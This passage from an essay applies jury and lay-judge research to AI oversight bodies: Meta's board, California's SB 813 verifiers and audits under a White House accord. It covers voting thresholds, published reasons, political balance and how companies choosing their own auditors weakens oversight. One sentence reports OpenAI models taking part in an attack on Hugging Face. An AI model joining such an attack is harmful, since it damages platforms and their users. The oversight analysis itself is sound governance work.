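The unanimity rule lets one juror block a conviction, but most boards decide by majority. If 14.6 percent of the population had attended a bail hearing, as in the bail survey, 85 percent of 12-person juries would include at least one person who had. Such people would hold a majority on about 0.5 percent of nine-member boards drawn from the same population.

This greatly weakens the prediction that one member with direct experience will change decisions. It weakens predictions about political groups less, because each group is large enough to be part of a winning majority.

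A board could restore some of the minority's power by requiring seven votes out of nine before an algorithm may use a fact about a person. Any three members could then block its use. This resembles the protection that unanimity gives a defendant, but it isn't politically neutral. Left-leaning people in the bail survey generally rated the use of facts as less fair, so a rule that makes blocking easy would favor them. Requiring seven votes to forbid a fact would favor conservatives and the company selling the algorithm.

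### Published reasons

A jury usually announces its verdict without explaining it. If a board has to explain its decisions, a member who dislikes a vendor or defendants needs an argument that colleagues will endorse. That should weaken the effect of plain prejudice, although people are good at finding respectable arguments for what they already want.

Publishing reasons probably also makes a board's composition matter less for public acceptance, as the Finnish experiment suggests. Jurors leave no record of their arguments, but a former defendant who loses a vote on a board can leave a written objection for a later board to take up. Conservative and liberal members can do the same, though members may start writing for the groups that nominated them instead of for their colleagues.

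### Communities and party labels

The fair cross-section rule assumes that a jury pool has a community to resemble, and a board that oversees a worldwide system has no such community. The rule could apply with little change to a county's bail board, which does have one.

Party labels are the clearest problem. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. That split is roughly proportional to the parties' strength in the House of Commons, but translating it into American liberals, moderates and conservatives would require deciding where the Liberal Democrats belong. The same problem would arise in every other country where people use Facebook.

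Meta's board would need 21 members, one more than it had in July 2026, to include one person from the left, one from the center and one from the right for each of its seven regions. Even then, "left," "center" and "right" would mean something different in each region.

Findings about American Democrats, Republicans and independents do not apply to a global board, but the broader Swedish finding that lay judges from different parties decide some cases differently probably does. A global board could balance its members' opinions on a recurring question, such as how much harmful speech a platform should tolerate to avoid removing legitimate posts.

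### Meta's board, California's verifiers and the accord's auditors

Three arrangements in place or under discussion in 2026 have quite different tasks. Meta's board most resembles a court because its panels usually apply existing rules to one post, and jury and lay-judge research fits that work fairly well. But in *What We're Working on Next*, co-chair Carozza (2026) announced plans for industry-wide guidance and a review of how Meta permanently disables accounts. A policy on account bans affects far more people than a ruling on one post, and members' political values should matter more in setting it because they must weigh one user's freedom to speak against other users' safety.

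California's arrangement is more technical. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations," expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider these organizations' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. It does not mention political balance or direct experience. Companies don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

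Nine days later, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on requiring large AI developers to accept verifiers in their labs. The resulting recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

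Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on this advice (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom plans executive order to speed up AI safety laws*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also wants to write independent verification into law. A bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

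The White House accord leaves more to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. The companies' own boards of directors will review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Unless the companies publish those reports, outsiders will know no more about the auditors' reasons than about a jury's.

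The jury research most relevant to verifiers and auditors concerns who controls selection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they choose. If 30 percent of auditing firms had standards loose enough to pass a certain unsafe model, a firm drawn at random would pass it 30 percent of the time. A company that compared five randomly drawn firms and hired the most lenient would get a pass 83 percent of the time. California's ban on fees that depend on results helps a little, but a firm that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please its client.

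People who run or work for audit firms have made similar complaints. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain business from stricter rules, but they may still be right about the incentive.

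A verifier can depend on a company even if the company pays it no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A politically balanced team of investigators would have needed the same credits.

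### Where political balance matters

Suppose a vendor says its bail tool wrongly labels 10 percent of low-risk defendants as high-risk. An auditor tests the tool on 1,000 low-risk defendants and finds that it mislabels 160, or 16 percent. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the vendor's figure is wrong whatever the auditor's politics. An auditor may check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one, but having a second team repeat the test is a better remedy than choosing auditors by party.

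Political quotas would also make technical bodies harder to staff. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. This limits the supply of qualified outsiders, and a quota would shrink it further.

Political balance is useful for deciding whether a 16 percent error rate is acceptable, because people with different values will disagree about it.

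The main objection to separating technical questions from values is that somebody has to decide which risks to measure and how much each one counts. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about which setting of a tool is safer. In an invented example, a bail tool on one setting wrongly flags 200 of every 1,000 defendants and misses 50 who go on to commit a crime. With a stricter test for flagging people, it wrongly flags 100 and misses 90. Someone who thinks a missed crime is twice as bad as a wrongly flagged defendant will prefer the stricter test, because its weighted total of errors is lower (100 + 2 × 90 = 280, against 200 + 2 × 50 = 300). Someone who thinks a missed crime is four times as bad will prefer the first setting (400 against 460).

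The objection applies to California's verifiers. Under the new law, an organization that wants to become a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and metrics, so it helps decide what counts as a risk. The British committee's report treats defining harms and acceptable risks as a separate regulatory gap from verifying safety claims, and gives each its own section. California's recommendations also include a power to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors. Checking whether a company has exceeded a cap is mostly technical, but setting the cap depends on how much progress people would give up to avoid a disaster.

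The objection is right about who should set the standards, but it doesn't follow that every team of testers needs political balance. California nearly created a separate commission to set them. Earlier drafts of the law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, specified the commission's membership, and a California Assembly analysis describes it writing standards for auditors to apply. The final law gives the job to the state agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has to consult consumer, labor and civil-society groups only "as appropriate." A commission would have been the natural place for political balance, and perhaps for people whom AI systems had harmed.

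The four experts who advised on California's recommendations had a similar role, and at least three had worked for the federal government under Democratic presidents. Someone's advice can't be predicted from their past jobs, but a conservative who disliked the proposed cap could reasonably ask who had argued against it.

Party may still be the wrong thing to balance on questions about AI risk. The California Senate, which includes both parties, gave SB 813 its final approval by 37 votes to none, though the law was easy to support because it forces no company to hire a verifier. Newsom and President Trump disagree sharply about whether safety rules should be mandatory. Even so, party quotas did almost nothing to balance concern about climate change in the British panels that Kalayci and colleagues simulated, and the same could happen with concern about AI. A standards body could ask candidates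 directly how they would weigh a small chance of a catastrophe against slower progress in medicine, and choose people who give different answers.

### Which jury findings carry over

| Finding from juries and lay judges | Carries over to boards? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The make-up of the jury pool can change verdicts on Black defendants | In part | Boards also judge individual cases, but a rule has no single defendant |
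| One person in a jury pool can matter a great deal | No | A juror can block a conviction and lawyers can strike people, while most boards vote by majority and have no strikes |
| Mixed juries discuss more facts and make fewer errors | In part | This could help with single cases, but members can't discuss facts that a company withholds |
| A small minority shifts colleagues' private opinions more than the group's decision | Yes | Majority voting gives a small minority even less power |
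| Lay judges' party affects some of their decisions | Yes, on questions of values | Lay judges also serve for years and can decide without unanimity, but party labels differ between countries |
| People with convictions lean toward the defense, and police officers toward the prosecution | In part | The leanings probably remain, but experience is worth more where no opposing side tests the company's account |
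| Control over selection changes who decides and can change results | Yes, more strongly | A company often chooses its overseers without an opponent |
| People who lose accept a decision more readily from a mixed panel | In part | A board's published reasons give them something else to judge it by |
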